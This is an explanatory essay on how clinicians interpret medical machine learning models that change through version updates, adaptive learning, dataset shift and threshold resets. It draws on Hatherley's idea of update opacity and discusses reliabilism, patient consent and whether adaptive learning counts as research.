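# Hermeneutic labour: how clinicians interpret a machine learning model that keeps changing

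## How clinical models change and what clinicians must interpret

Clinicians in many specialties now work with machine learning models, programs that find statistical patterns in past patients' records or images and use them to produce a diagnosis, a risk score or an alert from a new patient's data. A clinician still has to decide what the output means for this particular patient and how much weight to give it. This work is called hermeneutic labour, after hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. Clinicians get better at it partly by getting used to a tool, which causes a problem when the tool changes.

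Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, gives a hypothetical case. A doctor enters three findings, a, b and c, into a diagnostic system, gets diagnosis x, and acts on it. Developers then update the system. Later, the doctor sees a second patient whose symptoms and history match the first patient's in every relevant respect, enters a, b and c again, and gets diagnosis y. The doctor now has to assess the system as well as the patient. The newer version's diagnosis is not necessarily better, because retraining on extra data sometimes lowers a model's overall accuracy or worsens its results for particular groups of patients. Even the order in which developers feed in the training data can substantially alter the finished model.

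### Where the term comes from

Hatherley and Sparrow (2022), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, write of the "hermeneutic task of clinicians". Philosophers had already treated medicine as interpretation for decades. *The hermeneutics of symptoms* (2022) describes several competing accounts of this idea, including one that likens medical practice to reading a literary text. Leder (1990), in *Clinical interpretation*, identified four texts that a clinician reads: the illness as the patient lives it, the story that emerges in history-taking, the body on examination, and an "instrumental text" that diagnostic technologies produce. A model's risk score fits most naturally in the instrumental text.

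*Co-designing diagnosis* (Kudina and de Boer, 2021) extends this account to machine learning. It describes a doctor who repeatedly interprets symptoms and instrument readings against background knowledge and experience. Following the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, Kudina and de Boer hold that interpretation cannot start without prior judgements. Prior judgements can also cause doctors to miss things. In an experiment they recount, 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules, and 83% missed a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had inserted, most of them after looking straight at it. A doctor's sense of how a particular model behaves is also a prior judgement, and it is useful as long as it remains accurate.

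"Hermeneutic labour" is not an established term in medicine. The philosopher Ellie Anderson developed it to describe intimate relationships between women and men. *Hermeneutic Labor* (Anderson, 2023) defines it as a burdensome activity with three components: understanding one's own feelings, desires, intentions and motivations and expressing them intelligibly to others; working out other people's from their words and behaviour, even when they give little away; and comparing the two to resolve conflicts. By "labor" she means, broadly, burdensome activity that meets a need by transforming some given material. She distinguishes hermeneutic labour from emotional labour, the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term for managing feeling to present a suitable face and manner. In Anderson's example, a nurse performs emotional labour when she smiles and squeezes an elderly patient's hand through a story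 she has heard many times. She performs hermeneutic labour on the ride home, when she wonders whether that was the right response and whether she could admit next time to having heard the story before.

Much of this also applies to a clinician working with a model. The work is tiring and takes skill. It requires combining many impressions of the same model over time, some of it happens afterwards (when a biopsy result comes back, for example), and the people who benefit mostly don't see it. A model that outputs a score without reasons even resembles Anderson's uncommunicative partner. But a model has no feelings or intentions to discern, so the clinician instead interprets its pattern of performance, such as which patients it tends to be right about. Self-interpretation, so important in Anderson's account, is reduced to knowing how good one's own judgement is. Her central claim, that men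 exploit women's hermeneutic labour without returning it, rests on research about couples and does not transfer to hospitals without a separate argument.

The psychiatrist Awais Aftab brought the term into medicine soon afterwards. In *Hermeneutic Labor in Medicine and Psychiatry*, Aftab (2023) applies it to clinicians making sense of their patients and remarks that people seldom talk about clinicians in this way. The article does not discuss AI. Writers on AI have used similar terms. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) uses "semiotic labor" for making sense with a language model, and hypothesises that users do more of it when the system offers less friction. Another term appears in the title of *Invisible clinical labor driving the successful integration of AI in healthcare* (2022). Using "hermeneutic labour" to describe how clinicians interpret a model's output therefore extends Anderson's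 term and connects it to the older hermeneutics of medicine.

### From output to decision

The work between an output and a decision comes down to roughly five steps, though in a busy clinic they run together:

1. Read the output. What does "high risk" stand for, and above what score does the system raise a flag?
2. Recall how the tool behaves on cases like this one.
3. Weigh the output against one's own judgement of the patient.
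4. Act: order the scan, start the antibiotic, dismiss the alert.
5. Explain the decision to the patient, to a colleague, or in the notes to whoever reads them next.

A change in the model most undermines what clinicians remember about it. Someone who has used a system for a year has a mental model of what it does well, where it errs and when to rely on it. New users have nothing to unlearn, and Hatherley points out that the problem is most acute for users who know the old version and have confidence in it.

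Clinicians have more trouble reading the output when an update changes the threshold, the score above which an output counts as a flag, because the label on the screen stays the same while the score behind it changes. They then weigh the output wrongly because they rely on a faulty recollection. Accepting or dismissing an alert is physically no harder after an update, which is part of the danger, since nothing at that point slows the clinician down.

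Updates also make a model's recommendations harder to explain. Hatherley and Sparrow expect that clinicians who cannot tell what an update changed will struggle to say which factors drove a recommendation, or what would have led to a different one. They think this may happen even when the system's superior accuracy justifies relying on it. Hatherley later used the term "update opacity" for users' inability to say why a new version gives a different output from the old one for the same input.

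Clinicians can give an output too much weight or too little, and either error can kill a patient. In automation bias, they give it too much, letting an automated cue replace their own looking and thinking. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, cites a computer-aided mammography system on which radiologists relied so heavily that they became worse at detecting disease themselves. Alert fatigue is one way clinicians give an output too little weight. They respond less to the same type of alert as it recurs, and eventually they may ignore an important one.

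Both terms assume there is a right amount of weight to give a system's output, which depends on how the system performs now. Suppose a radiologist has learned, correctly, that a model's negative results on a certain kind of image are safe to accept. In April the maker releases a version that is worse on those images. The radiologist keeps accepting the negative results, and reliance that was well calibrated in March is now automation bias. Conversely, a nurse who has learned to dismiss an alert with many false alarms may keep dismissing it after a new version has fixed the problem.

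### Why models go out of date

Developers change models largely because the conditions in which the models are used change. Dataset shift is a mismatch between the data developers used to build a model and the data it now receives, and it can worsen the model's performance. Finlayson and colleagues sort its causes into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour.

The technological causes are often ordinary. A laboratory adopts a more sensitive test for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, and a detectable level no longer means what it did. A hospital switches to a new edition of the international diagnosis codes. One model for predicting hip fractures turned out to rely on particular scanner models and technicians. Routine updates to the electronic record can unintentionally change how a variable is defined, causing errors in a model that uses it.

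Populations change when an urban hospital acquires rural practices, or when a new disease arrives. Finlayson and colleagues also count new treatments as population changes. Statins, for example, left cardiovascular risk models miscalibrated, meaning that predicted risks no longer matched actual event rates. Behaviour changes too, as when recorded diagnoses of sepsis go up because payers reimburse it differently from other causes of death. A celebrity's illness brings in patients with few or no symptoms. Surgeons' ink marks on the skin affect the accuracy of dermatology classifiers. Clinicians can also start to behave differently because they have the AI system.

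The letter's main example comes from the University of Michigan's hospital, which used a model made by the records company Epic Systems to warn of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). As patients' characteristics changed in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, so did the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the model produced spurious alerts. The hospital's AI committee, which one of the letter's authors chairs, had the model switched off in April 2020. The letter attributes the problem to the change in patients and mentions no new version of the model.

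### Locked models, adaptive models and three ways to update

The parameters of a locked model, the internal numbers set during training, stay fixed in use until the maker releases a new version. An adaptive model keeps learning from new data after it enters use. A locked model can still change between versions, and a clinician whose model has just been updated is in the same position as the doctor with findings a, b and c.

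Adaptive models are attractive because they could tune themselves to one patient's physiology, or to one hospital's patients, and keep up as these change. Hatherley and Sparrow also warn that a model may pick up a false and dangerous association after deployment, when nobody is testing it as closely as before. It may undergo "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning overwrites old and performance suddenly drops.

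The updating scheme determines how often a model changes and what triggers each change. Hatherley distinguishes three schemes, drawing on *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021).

| Scheme | When the model changes | Monitoring of performance | Collection of new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Infrequently, in separate releases | Ad hoc: users' reports, an occasional audit | Ad hoc |
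| Dynamic | Regularly, still in separate releases | Continuous | Ad hoc |
| Continuous | Regularly, through a standing loop between monitoring and retraining | Continuous | Ongoing |

The term "dynamic" can be confusing because its meaning varies between papers. Jenkins and colleagues use "dynamic model" for a model that updates as data on new patients arrive, which is closer to Hatherley's continuous scheme than to his dynamic one.

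Conventional updates come at very different intervals. EuroSCORE, a risk score for heart surgery, got its second version in 2012, some 13 years after the first, although surgical outcomes had improved so rapidly that the original was soon out of date. QRISK, a cardiovascular risk score, is updated yearly. Clinicians can easily get to know a score that stays the same for 13 years, but their knowledge slowly becomes less accurate as patients and surgery change. Yearly updates keep the score closer to the truth, but clinicians must check each year whether their habits still suit it. With continuous updating, there may be no distinct release to prompt this check. Jenkins and colleagues note that a patient with stable risk factors could then get a different predicted risk simply because the model had changed, and they list such inconsistency among the reasons why healthcare rarely used continuously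 updated models when they wrote.

### A changed model or changed data

A clinician may notice that a familiar tool has started flagging a kind of patient it never flagged before. The maker may have released a new version that produces a different output from the same inputs. Or the model may be the same, but a change to something upstream, such as a scanner or a list of codes, means that the same patient is now represented by different numbers. It is also possible that the model and the measurements are unchanged but the patients are different. The same inputs then still produce the same output, but that output is wrong more often, as with fever and sepsis in Michigan.

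A new model release, a change of scanner and a shift in the patients look much alike to a clinician. Re-running a stored case would reveal a new release, since an unchanged model should return the same output for the same input, but that check is better suited to technical staff than to a busy clinician. Clinicians need to know which change has occurred because it determines how much of their experience with the tool to discard. After a new release, they have reason to doubt every case they remember. After a change of scanner, what they know still holds for images from the old machine. After a shift in the patients, they may be able to predict the tool's output perfectly and still be wrong about how much to trust it.

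Finlayson and colleagues want frontline clinicians to help detect dataset shift. They ask clinicians to flag models that seem to behave differently after a change to the record system or begin to over- or underpredict risk, and to consider frequently whether their own practice is atypical or has recently changed. This is sensible advice, and it makes the clinician a monitor of the tool as well as its user. The letter has no figures on how often clinicians catch a shift.

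Clinicians may find it hard to interpret a model that keeps changing. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of Google's mammography system at two London screening services, in which the system's output did not affect anyone's care. The team had set the threshold using data from 2016. On the 2023 images, the system marked 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other for recall, meaning further tests, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team moved the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

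Its underlying ability to separate cancers from normal breasts had not declined. The area under the curve, a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, was 0.98 in both the older and the newer data. But the meaning of a flag had changed, first because the incoming data differed and then, within weeks, because the team intervened. For a radiologist reading the mammograms, the second change amounted to an update, though nobody had retrained the model. Kelly and colleagues add that the screening population varied so much from week to week that drift is difficult to detect where cancer is this rare. They had figures from 12 sites, while a single radiologist sees only a fraction of those cases.

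### The same system in two places

The changes discussed so far occur in one system over time. Hatherley and Sparrow call this "diachronic evolution". They argue that the literature had neglected synchronic variation, the difference at the same moment between copies of one system at different sites. In their account, it arises when each copy of an adaptive model learns from local data. Hospitals differ in their patients, record-keeping and users' habits, and small differences in data can have large effects on what a model learns, so the copies drift apart. A doctor who enters the same inputs at two hospitals on the same day may get different outputs.

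Makers can sometimes prevent this through federated learning, in which the copies train jointly while each hospital's data stay on site. This method needs computing infrastructure and standardised data that many hospitals may be unable to afford. Hatherley and Sparrow also warn that keeping all the copies alike can disadvantage particular groups of patients, whom a locally tuned copy would have served better.

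Locked models avoid this mechanism, but to clinicians their behaviour can still seem to change. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) tested one algorithm on images from three devices and found that setting a separate threshold for each device cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. In the older images that Kelly and colleagues analysed, the Google system's recall rate was 10.9% on one manufacturer's newer machine and 6.3% on its older one. The software was identical in each comparison. A radiologist who reads images from both machines would still need to know which one a flag came from before deciding how much weight to give it.

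### Which changes are common in 2026

New versions of locked models are routine. Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, describe regular software updates to the commercial models that regulators have cleared. Shifts in the incoming data are an equally ordinary hazard. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026) lists software updates, imaging practices and population characteristics as sources of drift in performance. Resetting a threshold for a site or a device, as in the London and three-device studies, is also an ordinary change, although both studies were research evaluations and don't show how often hospitals do it in everyday use. Most of this recent evidence comes from imaging, particularly breast screening, so it provides little information about how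 often a sepsis alert or a readmission score changes.

Hatherley and Sparrow reported in 2022 that regulators had approved only locked systems for medical use, and that the US Food and Drug Administration was considering adaptive ones. That report is four years old, and it is uncertain how many continuously learning products clinicians use at the end of 2026. Clinicians are still most likely to encounter a locked model that gets a new version from time to time, while its incoming data keep shifting between releases.

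## The philosophical case that updates add interpretive work

Hatherley and Sparrow argued that adaptive models make outputs harder to interpret, and Hatherley later extended the argument to model updating in general. Laid out in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Clinicians have to decide how much weight an output deserves, and a mistake in either direction can harm the patient.
2. They cannot inspect the model's reasoning, so they go largely by what they have learned from using it.
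3. An update changes how the model behaves, and not always for the better.
4. Clinicians often cannot find out why the new version behaves differently.
5. After an update, therefore, they have to work out again how far to trust the model, and they have little to go on except more use.

The argument depends more on the claim that clinicians rely on experience than on the claim that misplaced trust harms patients, which few people would dispute. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) describe this experience as calibration that builds up over time, including knowing how to read a tool's warnings and fit its outputs into one's own decisions. A doctor who relies only on a tool's published accuracy has less of this knowledge to lose when the tool is updated.

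Hatherley and Sparrow made their point about change with adaptive models in mind. If clinicians meet a subtly different system at every encounter, they may find it very hard to be confident about how it is working. In that extreme case, clinicians barely accumulate experience with the tool.

The argument shows that clinicians need to do more interpretive work after an update, but not that they actually do it. A clinician who never notices the change carries on as before and spends no extra time, but patients bear the consequences. The extra work is also temporary, at least in principle. Hatherley cites an experiment in which people working with an updated model eventually recovered their earlier performance.

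Whether clinicians ever catch up depends on how often the model changes. Hatherley and Sparrow think that adaptive models may change faster than clinicians can adapt. They give no figures, so the ones in this example are invented. A radiologist might need to see about 20 cases of an unusual fracture, with their outcomes, to get a fair idea of how a model handles it. At two cases a month, that takes ten months. If the maker releases a new version every year, and each version handles these fractures differently, the radiologist has about two months to use that knowledge before the next release. With quarterly releases, the radiologist never learns enough about any version before it is replaced. For a common finding that turns up ten times a day, the same learning would take two days. So when cases are rare, a model can change too fast for its users even if it is updated once a year rather than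 continuously.

### What clinicians cannot see when a model changes

Hatherley's main addition to the argument is update opacity. He builds on a distinction that Anders Søgaard drew for deep neural networks, large models made of many layers of simple computing units. Training opacity means experts who inspect the network cannot say how its training data produced its parameters. Inference opacity means they cannot say why it turns a particular input into a particular output, because its millions of parameters are too many for anyone to hold in mind. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, which uses the same distinction, adds two other obstacles to understanding, deliberate concealment and users' lack of technical knowledge.

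As Hatherley defines it, update opacity occurs when even experts who inspect the system cannot, in general, explain why an input x now leads to output y when the previous version returned z. Unlike inference opacity, which concerns a single version, update opacity concerns the relation between versions.

Hatherley classifies update opacity as a subtype of inference opacity, which doesn't seem quite right if changes to the surrounding software count as updates. Suppose a hospital lowers the alert threshold on a sepsis model from 0.6 to 0.5. A patient who scores 0.55 now triggers an alert, but would not have before the change. Anyone who knows about the new threshold can explain why the result changed, even if nobody can explain why the model gave the patient 0.55. Some update opacity can therefore be removed without explaining how the model reaches its scores.

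Ferrario and Hatherley do count such changes, along with changes to data pipelines, interfaces and oversight procedures, if they can alter the outputs or what the outputs mean to users. They also relax the requirement to "say why". A clinician need only understand the main reason for the difference well enough to explain it and act on it, without having a full causal account of the update.

On this view, update opacity is a failure of access, which can happen in several ways. Sometimes the information doesn't exist in usable form, because nobody logged what changed or kept the old version's records. Sometimes it exists but the clinician can't get it, because it is buried in technical documentation, is split between departments, or arrives after the decision. And sometimes the clinician can see it but can't use it, because it is too technical, abstract or long. A doctor in acute care, for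 example, may be allowed to read the update documentation but have no realistic chance to do so. Hospitals can make things worse if their routines leave no room for getting a second opinion or raising doubts with someone more senior.

This account fits clinical work better than the original definition, which is about what expert humans can say in general. The same update can be clear to the engineer who retrained a model and opaque to the nurse who gets its alerts. But the newer account also makes the problem look more ordinary, because much of update opacity turns out to be poor record-keeping and communication, which makers and hospitals could fix. The original definition still applies to the remaining cases, where nobody can put into words how a retrained network's behaviour has changed.

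### Disagreeing with a model and with its earlier version

Update opacity matters most when the model and the doctor disagree. This raises what philosophers call the reconciliation problem, which is how users should revise their confidence in their own judgement when a model whose reasoning they cannot follow contradicts it. In Hatherley's example, a specialist sees a patient and chooses treatment x, but a neural network recommends treatment y. Both have the same evidence and, we assume, comparable skill, so neither recommendation is obviously the one to follow. The specialist could ask a colleague who disagreed what they had seen and why it mattered, but cannot question the network in this way.

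Clinicians disagree about what sort of colleague a model is. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study of melanoma detection, some participants who used AI for a second opinion treated it as a more expert colleague, and others as a peer or a less expert one. Physicians interviewed for *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* wanted to know the AI's reasoning when it departed from their own assessment. Medical students had fewer doubts about whose judgement should prevail. In *German medical students' views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of 833 respondents agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail over that of a well-tested and accurate algorithm, and 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should. These answers reflect professional loyalties, and perhaps whom students expect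 to be held responsible, but they don't measure whether physicians or algorithms are more often right.

A formula for combining the clinician's opinion with the model's does not remove the need to interpret an update. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model" in which the clinician and the algorithm each assign probabilities to the candidate diagnoses, and the two sets are added together and rescaled to sum to one. Suppose the doctor gives 70% to diagnosis x and 30% to diagnosis y, while the model gives 20% and 80%. The combined figures are 45% for x and 55% for y, so the doctor pursues y first. If an update moves the model to 50% and 50%, the combined figures become 60% and 40%, and x comes first, even though neither the patient nor the doctor's opinion has changed. The formula counts both opinions equally, and after an update the doctor has lost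 much of the basis for knowing whether the model's opinion should count that much.

An update adds a second disagreement, between versions of the model, to the one between the model and the doctor. Hatherley describes users as having to decide whether to defer to the previous system's output or trust the new one. But the doctor usually can't run the old version, and so compares today's output with a memory of what the model gave for a patient who seemed similar. The two patients may have differed in a way that affected the model's output but that the doctor didn't notice. Retraining also often starts from the existing model, so the versions are likely to share many of their mistakes, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two doctors who examined the patient separately.

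Still, the doctor can't disregard the earlier output, because the new version may be worse on this kind of patient. Hatherley suspects that mentally exhausted people will defer to the system or assume that the latest version is the best.

### Whether proven reliability is enough

All of this would matter much less if clinicians could rely on a model without understanding it, as computational reliabilism holds they can. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed this view for computer simulations from an older theory of knowledge, on which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. They named four sources of reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning. On this account, a person can be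 justified in believing an algorithm's output without examining how the algorithm works. The belief is justified if and only if a reliable algorithm produced the output, meaning one that gives true outputs most of the time.

In Durán's theory, technical performance is only one kind of evidence that an algorithm is reliable. The others are sound scientific practice in building and using it, and its acceptance by the relevant communities. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built a neural network that sorted ID photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal", with an area under the curve of 0.954. To check that the network was not merely memorising its examples, they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its average accuracy dropped to 48%. The network had met the usual technical standards, but Durán denies that this justified anyone in believing that a particular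 person was a criminal, since facial traits are no basis for such a belief.

For reliabilists, a careful update therefore need not break the justification, because Durán's definition requires developers to maintain an algorithm well as well as build it well. But not all the evidence carries over, since a history of successful use describes the version that was in use. Durán prefers to think of reliability as a tendency to give true outputs across a suitable range of cases. A new version has such a tendency, strong or weak, from its first day, but somebody still has to show how strong it is.

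Hatherley has two replies to the reliabilist. The first is that we usually don't know whether the doctor or the model is more reliable, and that claims of machine superiority have tended to weaken under scrutiny. This reply is losing force. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, starts from the premise that AI systems increasingly outperform clinicians at specific diagnostic tasks, and cites a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of AI models were more accurate than 85% of doctors. She also cites hospital models that missed up to two thirds of critical injuries, so the superiority is far from general. Still, a case for hermeneutic labour that depended on doctors and models remaining about equally reliable would not hold for long.

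His other reply doesn't depend on who is ahead. Reliability can be measured for the whole population, for the local community, for a protected group or for people with one disease, and the comparison may come out differently each time. An update can change the answer at one level and leave it alone at another, as these invented figures show:

| Share of diagnoses correct | 900 common cases | 100 rare cases | All 1,000 cases |
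|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 90% | 65% | 87.5% |
| Model, old version | 92% | 72% | 90% |
| Model, new version | 97% | 57% | 93% |

The model is more reliable overall than the doctor before the update, and by a wider margin afterwards. A doctor who always defers to whichever of the two is more reliable overall will therefore defer to the model both times. For patients with the rare presentation, deferring is good policy with the old version, but with the new one it causes eight extra misdiagnoses in every hundred.

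A reliabilist can fairly answer that the doctor should have looked at the column for rare cases, and the doctor should use such a column if someone has published one for the new version. But a patient belongs to many groups at once, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one of them. The figures also become less precise as the groups get smaller. With only 100 rare cases, each percentage in that column has a standard error of about five points, so the eight-point gap could easily be due to chance.

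The underlying problem is what Funer (2022), in *The Deception of Certainty*, calls an epistemic gap between statistical findings and the individual patient, who may be an outlier that the statistics obscure. Doctors narrow the gap with background knowledge and interpretation. Funer thinks this is true of medical evidence generally, so machine learning didn't create the problem. He also accepts that accuracy alone is often enough.

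A reliable average settles a single case by default. If a doctor has no particular reason to think the patient unusual, the average is the best guide available, and overriding it on a hunch will do more harm than good over time. It doesn't settle the case when the doctor knows something relevant about the patient that the average leaves out, and recognising such a case takes the kind of judgement that hermeneutic labour consists of. Reliabilists don't really deny this. A paper applying computational reliabilism to medical AI, summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), says that even recommendations from a reliable system should not be followed blindly and that humans must stay involved in the decision.

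In the study of 40,000 diagnoses, groups that combined humans and AI did better than either alone, because the humans and the AI made different kinds of mistakes. Always deferring to the better performer would lose that gain, which is another reason not to do it. A clinician who knows where the model errs can try to keep the gain, but an update puts that knowledge out of date.

Alex John London, a philosopher who writes on medical ethics, makes a related argument that medicine can use unexplained models just as it uses unexplained drugs. As Funer recounts it, London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for a long time with only a rudimentary idea of how it worked, and that they still prescribe lithium with a similarly limited understanding. This is a strong defence of black boxes, but it works less well for black boxes that change. Lithium stays the same from year to year, so whatever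 a psychiatrist has learned about its effects remains true of the next prescription. If manufacturers reformulated it every few months and kept the name, psychiatrists would want to know what was different, even though they had never known why the old formula worked.

London and the reliabilists could accept that and require makers to validate every version, as makers should. But Hatherley points out that patients depend on how well the clinician and the model perform together, which a test of the model alone won't measure. A new version can pass validation with a higher score and still lead to worse decisions for a while if its users expect the old version's errors.

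### Colleagues, guidelines and new drugs change too

Critics could say that worrying about update opacity in models but not in doctors is a double standard. A specialist who gave one answer in spring may give another in autumn without mentioning the change. Expert committees regularly revise clinical guidelines for diabetes and cancer, and many of the doctors who follow them couldn't explain the changes.

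Hatherley has several answers, some better than others. He first concedes part of the charge, that unexplained change causes trouble wherever it happens. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, recommendations on protective equipment in hospitals changed often and without clear reasons, and doctors became confused and distrustful. The concession is useful because it means the argument about models doesn't need to show that they are unique.

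He then says that a human expert can answer questions about why the advice is different this time. This is true, although people's explanations of their own judgements aren't always accurate, and a physician in *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* remarked that much of what doctors believe they do correctly may be flawed. But even an imperfect answer gives the listener something to test, since a colleague can read a new trial if the cardiologist mentions one.

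Nobody can question a guideline, but anyone can compare its old wording with the new. If a committee lowers the blood pressure at which treatment should start, every doctor can see which patients are affected, even without knowing the reason. The old and new versions of a retrained network, by contrast, differ in millions of numbers, and the only way to find out which patients are affected is to run both versions on many cases.

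Hatherley's remaining answers are weaker. He says that human experts are more robust to changes in what they know, while a small update to a model can alter its responses dramatically. That is possible, but how often it happens in real clinical systems would have to be measured. He adds that users are prone to automation bias, but this is also true when the model never changes. He also notes that one model can influence millions of decisions, far more than a human expert can. This makes an error more serious for the health system, but it doesn't make the model any harder for the individual doctor to interpret.

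Hatherley and Sparrow consider the objection that clinicians already adapt to change. Clinicians who work at several hospitals cope with devices set up in different ways, and diagnostic tools and treatments are always evolving, which is why the profession keeps training its members throughout their careers. They grant that changing performance doesn't by itself make adaptive models radically different. Their reply is based on speed, because the great attraction of these models is that they can improve faster than other tools and without human intervention.

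That reply is reasonable for continuously learning systems, but it is weak for the locked models that most clinicians use, since a hospital could easily fit a training session around a yearly release. For locked models, the argument has to rest on update opacity. Trainers can teach clinicians about a new drug because somebody knows what it does differently. If nobody can say what changed in the new version of a model, trainers can present only an overall accuracy figure. Where a maker releases updates rarely and can say which patients will get different results, continuing education can cover an update as it does a new guideline.

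### What doctors can tell their patients

Doctors also have to explain their advice. Funer argues that expertise enables a physician to advise, but that the advice is legitimate only if the physician could explain the reasoning for the patient to weigh. His example is the COVID-19 vaccination campaign of 2021, when recommendations shifted and sometimes reversed as reports of rare side effects came in. Researchers saw this as normal, but many patients found it unsettling and asked their doctors to make sense of it. The doctors could usually do so by citing the new findings, but a doctor whose model has reversed its recommendation may have none to cite.

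Some writers think opaque models damage the physician-patient relationship even without an update. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* warns of "machine paternalism", a return to the days when patients had to accept decisions without reasons. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that physicians who can't explain their decisions give less effective and less respectful care, however reliable the AI is. He would allow black boxes only for patients in desperate circumstances, or as a "co-pilot" whose results the physician can independently confirm. Updates do least harm in the co-pilot role because the physician checks each result anyway, but the physician then does all the work the model might have saved.

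Patients may demand less than philosophers do on their behalf. In the focus groups reported in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, participants generally said that their opinion of their doctor wouldn't change if the doctor used AI, and some trusted the doctor to judge when it would help. But they were discussing AI in general, not a tool that had changed since their last appointment. Their trust also assumes that the doctor knows the tool. They have in effect delegated the interpretive work, and they would have little way of noticing if an update had left the doctor unsure how to interpret the tool.

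Scholars of the consultation already describe the computer as a third party in the room, which takes up some of the attention that doctor and patient used to give each other. Hatherley and Sparrow suggest that a model whose outputs change over time may take up still more. They also suggest that doctors might start choosing which data to enter in order to steer an adaptive model, as people now try to train their Netflix recommendations. This is speculation, but if it happened, clinicians would be trying to shape the system while interpreting it.

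Hatherley and Sparrow's concern about informed consent is with updates to models that help deliver treatment, such as robotic surgery or, hypothetically, AI-guided radiotherapy. They note that updates to decision-support models are unlikely to affect consent, because doctors don't normally have to tell patients which technologies informed their advice. But a patient who returns for a second course of treatment may face different risks from the first time, and so may one who moves to another hospital with its own copy of the system. A standard information sheet won't cover this, and the manufacturer may be unable to say what the risks of a particular version are.

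Berz draws the line differently for English law, arguing that patients are entitled to know when an AI system plays a meaningful role in their diagnosis or treatment. If a system is known to do worse for a certain group, a patient in that group may be entitled to hear about it, because the extra chance of misdiagnosis can be a material risk. If nobody has tested the system on that group, doctors may not have to disclose this, because abstract uncertainty doesn't trigger the duty. Berz doesn't discuss the awkward consequence for updates. If the old version was known to do worse for some group and nobody has yet tested the new version on that group, the duty to warn could lapse even though doctors know less about how the system performs for those patients.

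*Artificial Intelligence in Biomedicine* offers a more relaxed legal view. Ordinary consent can cover even self-learning systems, provided the patient has agreed to their involvement and the physician keeps control of the final decision. Physicians needn't understand how the system works, but they must be aware of the potential benefits and risks of using it. That seems right, but an unexplained update takes away awareness of the risks, so the condition is harder to meet than it sounds. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* also sees no reason to change the norms of consent for AI, and concludes that doctors will have to explain more to satisfy them.

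*Legal protection of personal health information in medical AI applications in China* proposes another option, which is to replace the one-time signature with continuing disclosure and consent that patients can update. The proposal concerns new uses of patients' data, such as training a model, and not changes in the model's behaviour. Extending it to those changes would require someone to tell patients what had changed, so the clinic would have to know.

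### Whether using an adaptive model counts as research

Sparrow and colleagues (2024) make a more radical claim about consent. In *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research*, they argue that when a model learns from the patients it serves, there is a strong prima facie case for treating the learning as medical research and the patients as research subjects. *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence* had already noted this blurring of research and care, and suggested that patients who fear becoming research subjects during a routine examination would want to know whether a system was locked.

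Sparrow and colleagues argue that a model's learning after deployment should count as research. They count its first training as research because it uses patients' data to produce general knowledge, and they see later learning as essentially the same process. The patient would usually get the same benefit from a locked copy of the model, which suggests that the learning is for the sake of other people. Makers also profit when their product improves, so they have a motive to encourage its use on patients who don't need it, especially those with rare conditions, whose data are valuable. Sparrow and colleagues make an exception for a device that learns only from one patient for that patient's benefit, such as an implant that predicts one person's seizures.

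They also argue that approved learning can carry risk because clinicians must interpret how the model has changed. Even if the model only ever improves, clinicians who misjudge the change may trust it too much or too little. The risk to the patient then comes from the clinicians' outdated knowledge, not from a fault in the model.

If they are right, hospitals would need ethics committees to review the use of adaptive models and, on the face of it, written consent from patients, though a committee could waive or simplify this. Sparrow and colleagues admit that the burden might make some systems impractical. They consider whether the learning could instead count as quality improvement, meaning efforts to improve care in one place, which often escapes research review. They reject this as a general answer because most adaptive models would pass what they learn to other users, but they concede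 that the label looks more plausible for a copy that learns only from its own hospital's patients. Their case is therefore strongest for models that pool data across hospitals. It is weaker for a copy that only adjusts to changes in its own patients, because that looks more like maintenance than discovery.

Anthony Weiss, chief medical officer at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, published a commentary later that year. According to Mitchell (2024), in *How Should We Regulate Adaptive Machine Learning Systems In Medicine*, Weiss would treat an adaptive system as another kind of learning healthcare provider rather than a machine, and supervise it as senior physicians supervise trainees. He says that humans and machines are both fallible, biased and constantly adapting, and that apprenticeship is as old as medicine. The analogy has some force against the research claim, because trainees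 routinely learn from treating patients and no one enrols those patients in a study. But what a trainee learns doesn't normally go into a company's product. Supervision also takes work, since a senior physician has to watch the trainee, ask for reasons and gradually allow more independence. Clinicians supervising a model can only watch it, not ask for its reasons, so Weiss's proposal would formally assign them the interpretive labour that updates create.

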